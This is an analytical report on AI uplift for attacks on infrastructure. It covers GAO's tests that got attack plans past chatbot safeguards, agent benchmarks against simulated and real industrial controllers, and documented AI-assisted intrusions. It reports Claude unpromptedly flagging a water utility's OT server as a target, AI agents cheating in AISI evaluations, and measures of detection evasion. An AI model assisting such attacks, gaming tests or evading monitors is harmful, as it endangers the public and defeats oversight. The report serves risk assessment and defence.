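RAND's result should not reassure anyone about chatbots in 2026, because the study tested much weaker models, covered biology rather than infrastructure, and used only a few small teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, RAND's design is better suited than GAO's to finding out whether AI helped.

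A comparison might have made GAO's result look either more or less worrying. Experienced investigators can do a lot without a chatbot, so an untrained attacker might gain more from one than they did, but might also give up when the chatbot refused or fail to notice when it was wrong.

### What four successes can show

GAO accepted several of Anthropic's other criticisms, according to MeriTalk. It agreed that the results described the chatbots only as they were that spring, that four trials were too few for statistical significance, and that the results could not be used to rank the platforms.

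Four trials can establish little about reliability. If investigators have the same chance p of succeeding in each trial, and the trials are independent, their chance of succeeding in all four is p⁴. This is about 5% when p is 47%. By the usual 5% convention in statistics, GAO's four successes therefore rule out only success rates below about 47%.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats four different platforms and two different scenarios as repeats of one experiment. GAO ran only one trial on each platform. One success in one trial, by the same convention, rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten trials would have ruled out rates below about 74%.

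The same problem makes it impossible to rank the platforms. If one chatbot produced its plan in four hours and another took ten, the difference could easily be due to luck or to one scenario being harder. GAO would have had to run both scenarios on every platform several times to tell these explanations apart.

GAO's four successes still show that a user could get attack-planning information out of a commercial chatbot, and one would have been enough. Hassan's claim that it is "a question of when – not if" somebody will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack goes well beyond that finding. Whether the claim is right depends on two things GAO did not study: how many people want to carry out such an attack, and how many of them could manage the parts that a chatbot cannot do for them.

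### What the safeguards did

All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these measures with techniques that GAO calls common.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and concluded that only three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policies, according to Brinsa. Walsh described a similar discussion between GAO and one company, probably OpenAI, about more than 300 prompts, FedScoop reports. The company's representatives said that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh was unimpressed, because GAO had still obtained what it was looking for.

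A low failure rate per answer offers limited protection against someone who keeps asking. If each answer had an independent 3 in 325 chance of failing, a user who sent 50 prompts would have a 37% chance of getting at least one failure, and a user who sent 325 would have about a 95% chance. Answers in a real conversation are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may well do better than these figures suggest. However, a single bad answer is not a complete plan, and harmless answers can contribute to one. Counting the attempts that end with a usable plan would therefore be more informative than counting the answers that break a rule.

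One company suspended an investigator's account only after the tests, and two others deleted parts of the chat histories the following day. These two were apparently the grid platforms, since Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says both grid platforms later removed some of what they had provided. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safety measure or an error.

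A user who has saved a plan keeps it even if the company deletes the conversation or suspends the account. Warning the police at that stage could still help, because an attacker must then obtain materials and get to the site. Hassan has called for AI companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. The value of such reports would depend on whether companies could tell the few dangerous users from the many who are curious, writing fiction or doing research.

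SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that GAO had tested accounts that the company trusts more than most. It moderates some accounts more lightly than others, and says the paid US-based accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. This policy is sensible if payment makes users easier to identify. But an attacker can apparently get lighter moderation by buying a subscription, although this would leave a payment record.

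Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said that it uses several layers of safeguards because any single one can fail. This is a reasonable approach, but the layers that act before an answer appears serve a different purpose from those that act afterwards. GAO's tests show that the earlier layers failed. They provide much less evidence about whether the later ones would have led to an arrest.

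### Whether newer models would do better

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. Google noted the investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI listed changes to its training and moderation. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company has made considerable safety improvements, including with its GPT-6 models.

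OpenAI offered the most specific evidence. It gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, the requests that had produced the 325 responses, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. According to OpenAI, Astra also refused the prompts that had led to the three substandard answers. GAO did not verify this independently.

Even if OpenAI is right, rerunning old prompts is an easier test than GAO's, because GAO's investigators adapted their approach to each chatbot's answers. If Astra had refused a request, they would have tried something else, whereas a rerun just continues to the next prompt on the list. The older models had also passed a test of this kind, since they refused the prompts GAO had prepared in advance. To find out whether Astra is safer against a persistent user, new investigators would have to test it from scratch.

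An earlier case also gives reason to doubt that a new model solves the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results of safety tests they had run on each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave detailed instructions for terrorist attacks. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT-5, released after those tests, was significantly better at resisting malicious requests.

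Less than a year later, GAO obtained information for an attack from models that included the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's statement may still have been true, because a model can resist better than its predecessor and still fail. But GAO's result shows that improvement over an earlier version is weak evidence that the new one resists well enough.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because GAO withheld its prompts and methods to keep anyone from copying them. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked for more detail so it could reproduce them. GAO was right not to publish the material, but it could do more good by sharing it confidentially with the companies, or with an independent team that could repeat the tests on current models. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has said she will look into requiring more rigorous safety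 testing.

### Railways and other infrastructure

Only two of GAO's four tests concerned infrastructure, and both involved physical attacks on the electrical grid. The tests did not cover attacks on railways or water systems, or breaking into industrial control systems. RAND's experiment did not involve infrastructure, and Liberal.gr's account of the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic mentions no railway scenario.

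A chatbot that could produce a largely viable plan to attack the grid could probably produce one for a railway too, though this is a rough guess. The grid plans combined public information about possible targets with general advice on how to attack them, and railways publish a good deal about their routes and services.

But such a plan might add very little to what an attacker could work out unaided, as the 2024 arson attacks on the French high-speed network suggest. In a railway version of GAO's test, experts could judge a plan viable and we still might not know whether the chatbot had made any difference. A comparison group would be even more important for railways than it was for the grid.

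Chatbots also leave the physical work to the attacker. Walsh told Cybernews that the AI cannot go to the shop for you. He said a chatbot is like a tool that can plan a holiday, while an AI agent is like one that might someday book it. In computer security, he said, agents already carry out tasks themselves. An agent that could break into a control system and operate it would help with access and execution, the two steps that GAO's chatbots left to the attacker.

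## Tests of AI agents on industrial control systems

In 2026, several groups tested how far AI agents could get in breaking into and operating industrial equipment on their own. By August, the best agents had broken through an undefended practice network into a simulated industrial control system, and had used real controllers to push simulated processes into hazardous states.

These results are better evidence than GAO's about what AI can do without an expert's help. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen at a working plant with staff, alarms and independent safety equipment.

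### How the tests work

Researchers give the agent a task, such as changing the state of a simulated device, along with software tools and a connection to the target. The agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, actions or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

The limit on tokens per attempt can affect an agent's score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its largest cyber tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that performance would probably keep improving beyond that limit. An agent may therefore fail because it ran out of tokens rather than because it lacked the ability, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more.

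After the attempt, the researchers check the device's state, because an agent can be wrong about whether it succeeded. This check doesn't necessarily show how the agent produced that state. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that exploits a flaw in the test may get a high score without having the skill being tested, although being good at finding unintended shortcuts would also help a real attacker.

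### Simulated substations

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested AI agents on 81 tasks about digital substations, where computers control the switches and protective equipment of a power grid. The agent had to interpret configuration files in 30 tasks and analyse recorded network traffic in another 30. The remaining 21 were live tasks, in which it explored a simulated device over a network and often had to change the device's settings.

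The researchers tested five models and averaged the results over three runs. They also compared agents that had only general-purpose software with agents that had tools written for communicating with substation equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 86.4% overall. That figure apparently combines runs with and without the special tools, because the detailed results show 82.5% without them and 95.1% with them.

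| Model | Live tasks, no special tools | Live tasks, special tools | All tasks, no special tools | All tasks, special tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

Keppler and colleagues conclude that agents do worse when they move from reading files to acting on a live device. Most models fit this pattern, with four of the five scoring lowest on live tasks without the special tools, and three still doing so with them. GPT-5.1's 98.1% on live tasks does not fit, since it was the model's best result in any of the three groups. Agents could usually find out what a device contained, but they often failed to change a particular setting.

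So the conclusion describes the typical agent in the test. The best agent is more relevant to risk because an attacker can choose which model to use. With the right tools, the best agent failed only about one in fifty live attempts.

GPT-5.1 gained 38 percentage points on live tasks from the special tools alone. The model could evidently work out much of what it needed to do but had trouble putting its commands into a form that the equipment would accept. That is a serious obstacle for a novice working alone, but a much smaller one for a group with a good programmer, because somebody only has to write the tools once. A more capable agent might write them itself, but CritBench is a poor test of that because GPT-5.1's typical run lasted 25 seconds and cost three cents.

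The short runs also show how small these tasks were compared with the months of reconnaissance before the 2015 attack in Ukraine. CritBench's simulated device was not connected to a grid, so a successful command only changed a value in a program. The test can show whether an agent gave the right command, but not whether that command would have caused a power cut.

In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids*, Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on planning attacks rather than carrying them out. They gave small, freely available models a complete map of a 14-node textbook grid and its communications network, and compared the models' choices with a simulation of how failures would spread. With structured instructions, the models' picks for the three most critical points in the communications network agreed with the simulation's by up to 100%,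 compared with about 33% without such instructions. Agreement on complete attack routes never exceeded 48%. Both results are weak evidence about real attackers, who would first have to obtain the map.

### Real controllers and simulated processes

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) replaced the simulated device with four real commercial industrial controllers, connected to computer models of simple processes such as filling tanks and heating. The controllers ran as they would in a plant, and the simulated processes responded to them. An agent had one hour and 100 actions to force the process into a specified hazardous state and keep it there for 30 seconds.

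The agent started with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and some live readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of the controller's values affected the process. The researchers first confirmed that each process stayed stable for an hour if nobody interfered. They also confirmed that a script written with inside knowledge could reach the objective, so an agent's failure couldn't be due to an impossible task.

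Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of controller and process three times. Of the 240 attempts, 75 (31.3%) succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts. It succeeded at least once with every combination, but all three times with only nine. The next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded 15 times.

The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 240 |
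|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Met the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures happened at the first or last stage of an attempt. In 98 attempts, the agent never read any data. Agents that could read data could nearly always change it too, but 62 attempts then failed because the agent couldn't produce or sustain the intended effect while the controller counteracted it.

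Real attackers seem to have similar trouble. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky researchers described many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". If attackers can reach machinery but don't know how to harm it, the 62 failures suggest that agents often lack that knowledge too.

GPT-5.5 is an exception. It met the full objective in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it changed a relevant value. Eight of its ten failures came before it had changed any relevant value. It had little trouble understanding the process, and its main obstacle was getting an unfamiliar controller to respond.

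Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers once had to gather knowledge of a specific target in advance, whereas a capable agent can now recover some of it during the attack. Their results support this for tanks and heaters, which respond quickly and fairly predictably. This weakens the argument that a lack of engineering knowledge will keep attacks rare. But the results don't show that an agent could do the same with a uranium enrichment plant or a regional power grid, where a change may have delayed or distant effects that the agent can't see.

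More detailed readings clearly helped the agents, even in these simple processes. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers repeated 90 of the attempts with such readings. Among agents that changed a relevant value, the share that met the full objective rose from 44% to 64%. An attacker with poorer readings than the agents originally had would presumably do worse than 44%.

### Getting from the office network to the machinery

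PLCBench's agents began with a connection to the controller, which a real attacker usually has to obtain by breaking into other computers first. AISI tests this longer route on cyber ranges, simulated networks where agents can attempt attacks without harming anyone. Its agents still don't have to make the initial break-in, because they begin with access to one part of the network.

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has no industrial equipment. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

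In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate range, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the office IT sections, so its failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

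AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview the following month. It finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In the post announcing these results, AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the corporate range in three of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), published a few days after AISI's first announcement, had reported two of ten.

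With only ten attempts, these rates are very uncertain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at the corporate range, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Three successes in ten on Cooling Tower are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The first completion is more informative than the rate because it shows that a model can complete the whole sequence without help.

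AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes no later Cooling Tower result. The May figure may well understate what the best models could do by the end of the year. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, says that OpenAI's newer model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Irregular's tests were not specific to industrial systems, so they are only indirect evidence about how Astra would do on Cooling Tower.

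Attackers can avoid the safeguards on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. On the corporate range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the previous November. A full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

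If that lag held, an open-weight model might match the newer Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In July, AISI also found that Kimi K3, a newer model whose developer had announced it would release the weights, trailed the leading closed American models.

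### No comparable test for railways

A search of research preprints found no test of AI agents on railway signalling or train control. The search was narrow, and rail operators or governments may have run unpublished tests. The closest paper, *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), is about how engineers check the data used by the European Train Control System and how language models might fit into that work.

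Some of the skills in the existing tests would carry over to railways. An agent that can read a substation's configuration files can probably learn to read a railway's, and the office networks of rail and power companies have a lot in common. The last stage, interfering with signalling, is harder to judge because engineers generally design signalling so that a fault stops trains instead of letting them collide. An agent that reached this stage might therefore cause long delays without being able to cause a crash. A useful railway test would have to score delays and crashes separately, since a single success rate would not distinguish between them.

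### What simulations leave out

The most obvious omission from these tests is people trying to stop the attack. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. PLCBench had no operators who could notice that a tank was too full.

The risk of detection could substantially lower an agent's success rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the 32 steps in the corporate range had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who could end the attack. The attack would go unnoticed with probability 0.95³², or about 19%, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time when nobody is watching would succeed about 12% of the time. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, it would succeed about 43% of the time.

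A large power company with a security team might be closer to the first case or do better. A small water company may have nobody watching its network, which would make AISI's test fairly realistic. Agents could also learn to attract less attention, although Irregular found little sign of progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion measure, which presumably reflects how well a model avoids detection, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

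*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), argues that tests now probably need active defenders because simpler settings no longer challenge agents. It acknowledges that such tests are much more expensive and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. I think the expense is justified, since we would learn little from another perfect score on an undefended network. AISI says it is adding defences to its ranges.

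PLCBench also did not include an independent safety system. In a well-designed plant, safety interlocks prevent dangerous actions or shut equipment down even if an attacker has taken over the main controller. PLCBench's controllers had some protective logic, which made certain objectives harder, but an independent system would probably prevent many of the hazardous states that agents achieved. It might not prevent disruption, because a plant that shuts down safely still stops supplying water or power.

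Simulations can also make equipment more uniform than it really is. Zhou and colleagues ran the same processes on a software controller that used one common communication method. All 60 attempts on it changed a relevant value and half met the full objective, compared with 57% and 31% of attempts on the four real controllers. Among attempts that changed a relevant value, success rates were similar, at 50% on the software controller and 55% on the real ones. The software controller therefore overstated how easily agents would get through to the equipment, but not how often they would succeed after getting through.

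Even that difference depended heavily on the choice of controllers. Agents read data in 118 of 120 attempts on two of the real controllers but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. A plant full of old or customised equipment might therefore stop most agents, even if common equipment barely slows them down. This dependence on equipment is also a reason to be careful with CritBench, which used no commercial equipment. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated device can't replace research on manufacturers' own systems.

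None of the tests measured physical damage. Keeping a simulated tank too full for 30 seconds might correspond to a flood, a ruined batch or little harm, depending on the plant. PLCBench also involved only one controller at a time, and success against one is at most a small part of a coordinated attack like the one in GovAI's $100 billion grid scenario.

Finally, the tests stop when a real operator would begin to recover. PLCBench counted an attempt as successful even if the process later returned to normal. In Ukraine in 2015, operators limited the harm from an attack by recovering quickly by hand, yet any of these tests would have scored that attack as a complete success. To estimate how long an outage would last, researchers would have to let experienced operators respond and time their recovery. They would also have to test whether an agent could interfere with the recovery, which might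 matter more than how quickly it caused the fault.

Most of these omissions make the agents look more dangerous than they would be at a real plant, but an attacker might also have help that the agents lacked in these tests. The agents worked alone, whereas a person directed the AI models in the Monterrey intrusion, and someone who knows industrial equipment could help an agent that was stuck on an unfamiliar controller. PLCBench's limit of 100 actions may also have cut off some attempts that would have succeeded, since 40 of the 48 attempts that found one controller but never read it used all 100 actions. Trials with human participants could measure how much better a person and an agent would do together.

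## AI-assisted break-ins at infrastructure operators

Real attackers already use AI in roughly the way such trials would study. In 2026, investigators described several break-ins in which commercial AI models did much of the technical work, including one at a water utility serving about five million people. No public report links any of these intrusions to a physical effect. Attackers using AI-written code evidently reached operational technology (OT) in only one campaign, against industrial controllers in the United States.

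That autumn's attacks on refrigeration in Europe did spoil food, but nobody has established whether the attackers used AI. The documented cases are therefore much better evidence about AI's usefulness inside office networks than about its usefulness for disrupting machinery.

| Case | What AI did | OT reached? | Physical effect? | What the attacker could have done without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
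| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Planned, wrote tools, spotted a route towards OT | No | None found | Probably similar data theft, more slowly; perhaps no attempt on OT |
| US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Wrote scripts | Yes | None reported | Unclear, because nobody has named the attackers |
| ZionSiphon malware, found June 2025 | Probably wrote some of the code | None reported | None reported | Perhaps an equally useless program |
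| Aur0ra gang, April–May 2026 | Gave advice and carried out commands | None reported | None reported | Probably similar attacks, more slowly |
| ARTEX attack tool, from August 2026 | Automated many stages of intrusions | None reported | None reported | Experts could do much of it, against fewer targets |
| Transport and water organisations in Latin America, April–June 2026 | Probably fixed scripts that had failed | None reported | None reported | Unclear; the attackers were struggling |

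### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole a large amount of data. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the Israeli start-up Gambit Security discovered the break-ins because the intruder had left evidence publicly accessible online, including long conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

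The extent of the campaign is disputed. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and the water utility. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention.

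The evidence about the water utility is stronger because a second company examined it. Gambit asked Dragos to assess the danger to the utility's industrial systems, and Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) reports that the utility serves roughly five million people.

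The intruder used Claude to help plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the software for it. The intruder then used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected information and turn it into structured reports in Spanish.

After getting into the utility's office network in January, the intruder told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the operational technology (OT) that monitors and controls the utility's equipment. The intruder had not asked Claude to look for OT, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude identified the server's purpose, classed it as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

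Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and directed two rounds of automated login attempts. Both failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that he had reached any control system or been able to see the utility's industrial operations.

An ordinary login apparently stopped the attempt. Because Claude never got past the login, nobody can tell from this case whether Claude would have known what to do with the utility's pumps and valves.

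### Did AI make OT more visible?

Dragos concluded that AI had made OT more visible to an intruder who was already inside an office network and had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. The record supports this well, since Claude mentioned OT unprompted within hours of the intruder's arrival. But this is only one case, and a model might overlook a similar server in another network.

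The intruder could probably have done much of the rest without AI. Gambit found that he had broken into several of the other victims' systems by hand, and Dragos says that the AI-written tools used publicly documented techniques. AI mainly saved time. Dragos estimates that it cut tool development from days or weeks to hours, but nobody timed a similar intruder working without AI.

Even discovering the server may not have required much expertise, since anyone who noticed it could probably have identified its purpose with a web search. But the intruder was after data and might never have looked. If so, Claude's main contribution was to draw his attention to the server.

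The claim that he knew nothing about OT is less well supported. Dragos's analysis says he "did not demonstrate" meaningful knowledge, but the Dragos page promoting the full report says he had none and that the AI provided it. The lack of demonstrated knowledge is weak evidence that he had none, because a person who leaves the technical work to Claude has little occasion to show what he knows.

The same page argues that far more intruders specialise in office networks than in OT, so AI could steer a large group towards a new kind of target. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 intruders get into utilities' office networks in a year, 20 of them go on to attack OT, and 5% of those succeed, which makes one success. If AI prompts another 40 to try, the total would rise to three on average if the newcomers are equally capable, or to 1.4 if only 1% of them succeed.

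The size of the increase therefore depends on how much AI helps the newcomers after pointing them towards OT, which Dragos's other conclusion addresses.

### Does AI add anything specific to OT?

Dragos also concluded that current models provide no new capabilities specific to OT. The Monterrey intrusion is weak evidence for this because the intruder never got into the OT network, where such capabilities would have mattered. But Dragos also drew on the many other intrusions it has investigated.

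The word "novel" also makes the conclusion narrower than it sounds, because a model can help a beginner a great deal without doing anything an expert would find new. In CritBench and the other tests of agents on industrial equipment, the best models carried out operations that control engineers already understood, which would greatly help an attacker who did not understand them.

A conclusion from May 2026 also may not describe the models available at the end of the year. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, endorsed Dragos's reading in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) but qualified it, writing that AI was lowering the barrier to targeting operational technology (OT) without introducing new techniques "(yet)".

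Dragos sells software for monitoring OT networks, and its main recommendation is that operators monitor their OT networks, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem sound urgent. But it also says, against that interest, that AI adds nothing novel, and it complains that some public discussion has amplified "fear and hype". Its commercial interest casts more doubt on its recommendations than on its account of the intrusion.

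### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

According to Claims Journal, Anthropic told Bloomberg in February that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It acknowledged that the intruder had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, but said Claude had continued to refuse some requests during the campaign. It also said a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had additional ways to disrupt misuse.

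OpenAI said that it had identified attempts to use its models in violation of its policies, that the models had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit said that the intruder had received advice from ChatGPT on moving through networks and on the risk of detection, and Dragos found that GPT models had processed the collected data.

These accounts are partly compatible if the models refused openly malicious requests but accepted others. Sorting stolen records and summarising them in Spanish, for example, looks much like office work. OpenAI would have to release more detail to settle the matter.

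Both companies made these statements before Dragos published its report in May, so neither statement covers the attempt to reach OT. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August both companies and more than 100 others signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The warning covered water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, but it was a forecast and did not describe what had happened in Monterrey.

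### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

The attackers described in the joint US warning of August 2026 got further than the Monterrey intruder. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that the attackers used AI-generated scripts that could read and change data in industrial controllers. The agencies list both reading and writing data among the attackers' activities.

The agencies did not report that anyone had disrupted a process. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. But an attacker who can change data in a controller is much closer to causing a physical effect than one who can't log in to a server outside the OT network.

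AI's contribution is less clear. The scripts relied on public information and freely available software for communicating with such controllers, so a programmer who knew the equipment could have written them. The agencies did not say who the attackers were. AI might only have saved an experienced state team some time, but a group that had never worked with industrial equipment might have been unable to write the scripts without it. The agencies also do not explain in the advisory's main text how they knew that AI had generated the scripts.

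According to Greig, about two weeks before the warning, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions from a separate campaign, allegedly involving Iranian attackers. His account doesn't mention any use of AI in those intrusions, and the release of the advisory soon afterwards isn't evidence that they were AI-assisted.

### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon is malware apparently intended to disrupt Israeli desalination and water treatment plants. A sample surfaced on 29 June 2025, just after that month's war between Israel and Iran (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Darktrace published an analysis of it in April 2026, and some reports described the malware as a serious threat to water supplies.

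Darktrace did not think the sample worked and described it as unfinished. SecurityWeek reports that the functions meant to interfere with water treatment were unlikely to have any effect in a real plant. A Darktrace executive said in SecureWorld's *ZionSiphon* that the sample was either a development version or the work of an unsophisticated attacker.

He also argued that software capable of targeting industrial processes was no longer exclusive to well-funded state programmes. A program that doesn't work is poor evidence for that, because it shows only that someone outside the few known state teams may have wanted to build such software, not that they could.

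In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, analyst Jimmy Wylie called the program a poor attempt to generate OT malware with a language model. He found so many errors that it would fail even with the small correction that some reports had suggested would make it work. He thought its developers would need months of research into the target plant to make it work, and would probably have to break into the plant's network to gather information.

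The claim that AI helped write ZionSiphon is plausible but unproven. The program looks for files and software with names that do not exist in real plants, which Dragos considers likely guesses by a language model. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon*, from another industrial security company, also treats the invented names as signs of AI-generated code. Language models do make up plausible names like these, but a person unfamiliar with desalination plants could do the same. Nobody has published chat logs or other direct evidence that AI was used.

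Analysts also disagree about how well ZionSiphon's author understood water treatment. Dragos saw little or no knowledge of desalination, while DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* found a coherent design and a structured idea of how water treatment works. Both could be right if the author understood the process in general, perhaps from a chatbot, but got every local detail wrong. DomainTools also raises the possibility that ZionSiphon was psychological warfare, in which case it did not have to work.

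If AI did write the code, ZionSiphon is an example of bad advice. Its errors resemble those in GAO's grid plans, where the chatbots got local details wrong, but ZionSiphon's were more damaging because the program depended on those details. The author evidently had no realistic equipment to test on, since the invented names would have failed immediately. In the Mexican campaign, Claude improved its tools by running them and correcting what went wrong. ZionSiphon is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a recent AI agent and access to a real controller.

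### How much faster AI makes an intruder

Of these cases, only the Aur0ra case provides a numerical estimate of how much AI helped the attacker. Aur0ra is a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that broke into at least seven companies with help from Cursor, an AI coding assistant owned by SpaceX. Reuters identified six of the victims: three manufacturers (in Belgium, Germany and Italy), a pharmaceutical distributor, a title insurance company and an agency that vets helicopter landing sites. None of the six runs a power grid, a water system or a railway.

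Gambit found a server that the gang had accidentally left open to the internet. It contained 28 chat sessions with a Cursor agent, dated from 8 April to 21 May 2026. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, the hackers typed short commands, and the agent replied with technical advice or carried out the work. Gambit said the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less capable than Anthropic's best models.

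Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster". He was guessing from the logs, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. If he was right and "faster" refers to the rate of work, an intrusion that takes ten days without the agent would take 6.7 to 7.7 days with it, and a gang that worked continuously could attack 30% to 50% more victims in a year.

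Sela's estimate seems modest next to Dragos's claim that Claude cut days or weeks of work to hours, but the two may be compatible because Dragos was describing developing tools and Sela was describing the whole intrusion. Suppose tasks that make up a third of an intrusion become ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The intrusion then takes 0.67 + 0.033 = 0.70 of the original time, so the attacker works about 43% faster overall.

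The report mentions no attempt to reach OT at any of the companies and no interference with production. Aur0ra wanted money, and ransomware gangs were attacking companies like these before AI agents existed. The gang could probably have carried out similar attacks without Cursor, though perhaps fewer.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers were using ARTEX, a free program in which several AI agents carry out many stages of an intrusion. Its developer designed it for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with the owner's permission. He withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating.

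In an alert published in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that hackers had been using ARTEX since at least August and that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It also said that people with minimal technical expertise could use ARTEX to attack many targets at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the security company CrowdStrike had linked ARTEX to a Chinese group's breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days.

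Speed alone is weak evidence of uplift. CrowdStrike reported that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to spread from the first computer they compromised to another. This measures a different part of an intrusion, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but skilled intruders evidently did not need ARTEX to move quickly. The number of simultaneous targets is more impressive. So is the FBI's claim that beginners can manage them, though it would be more convincing with an example of a beginner who did.

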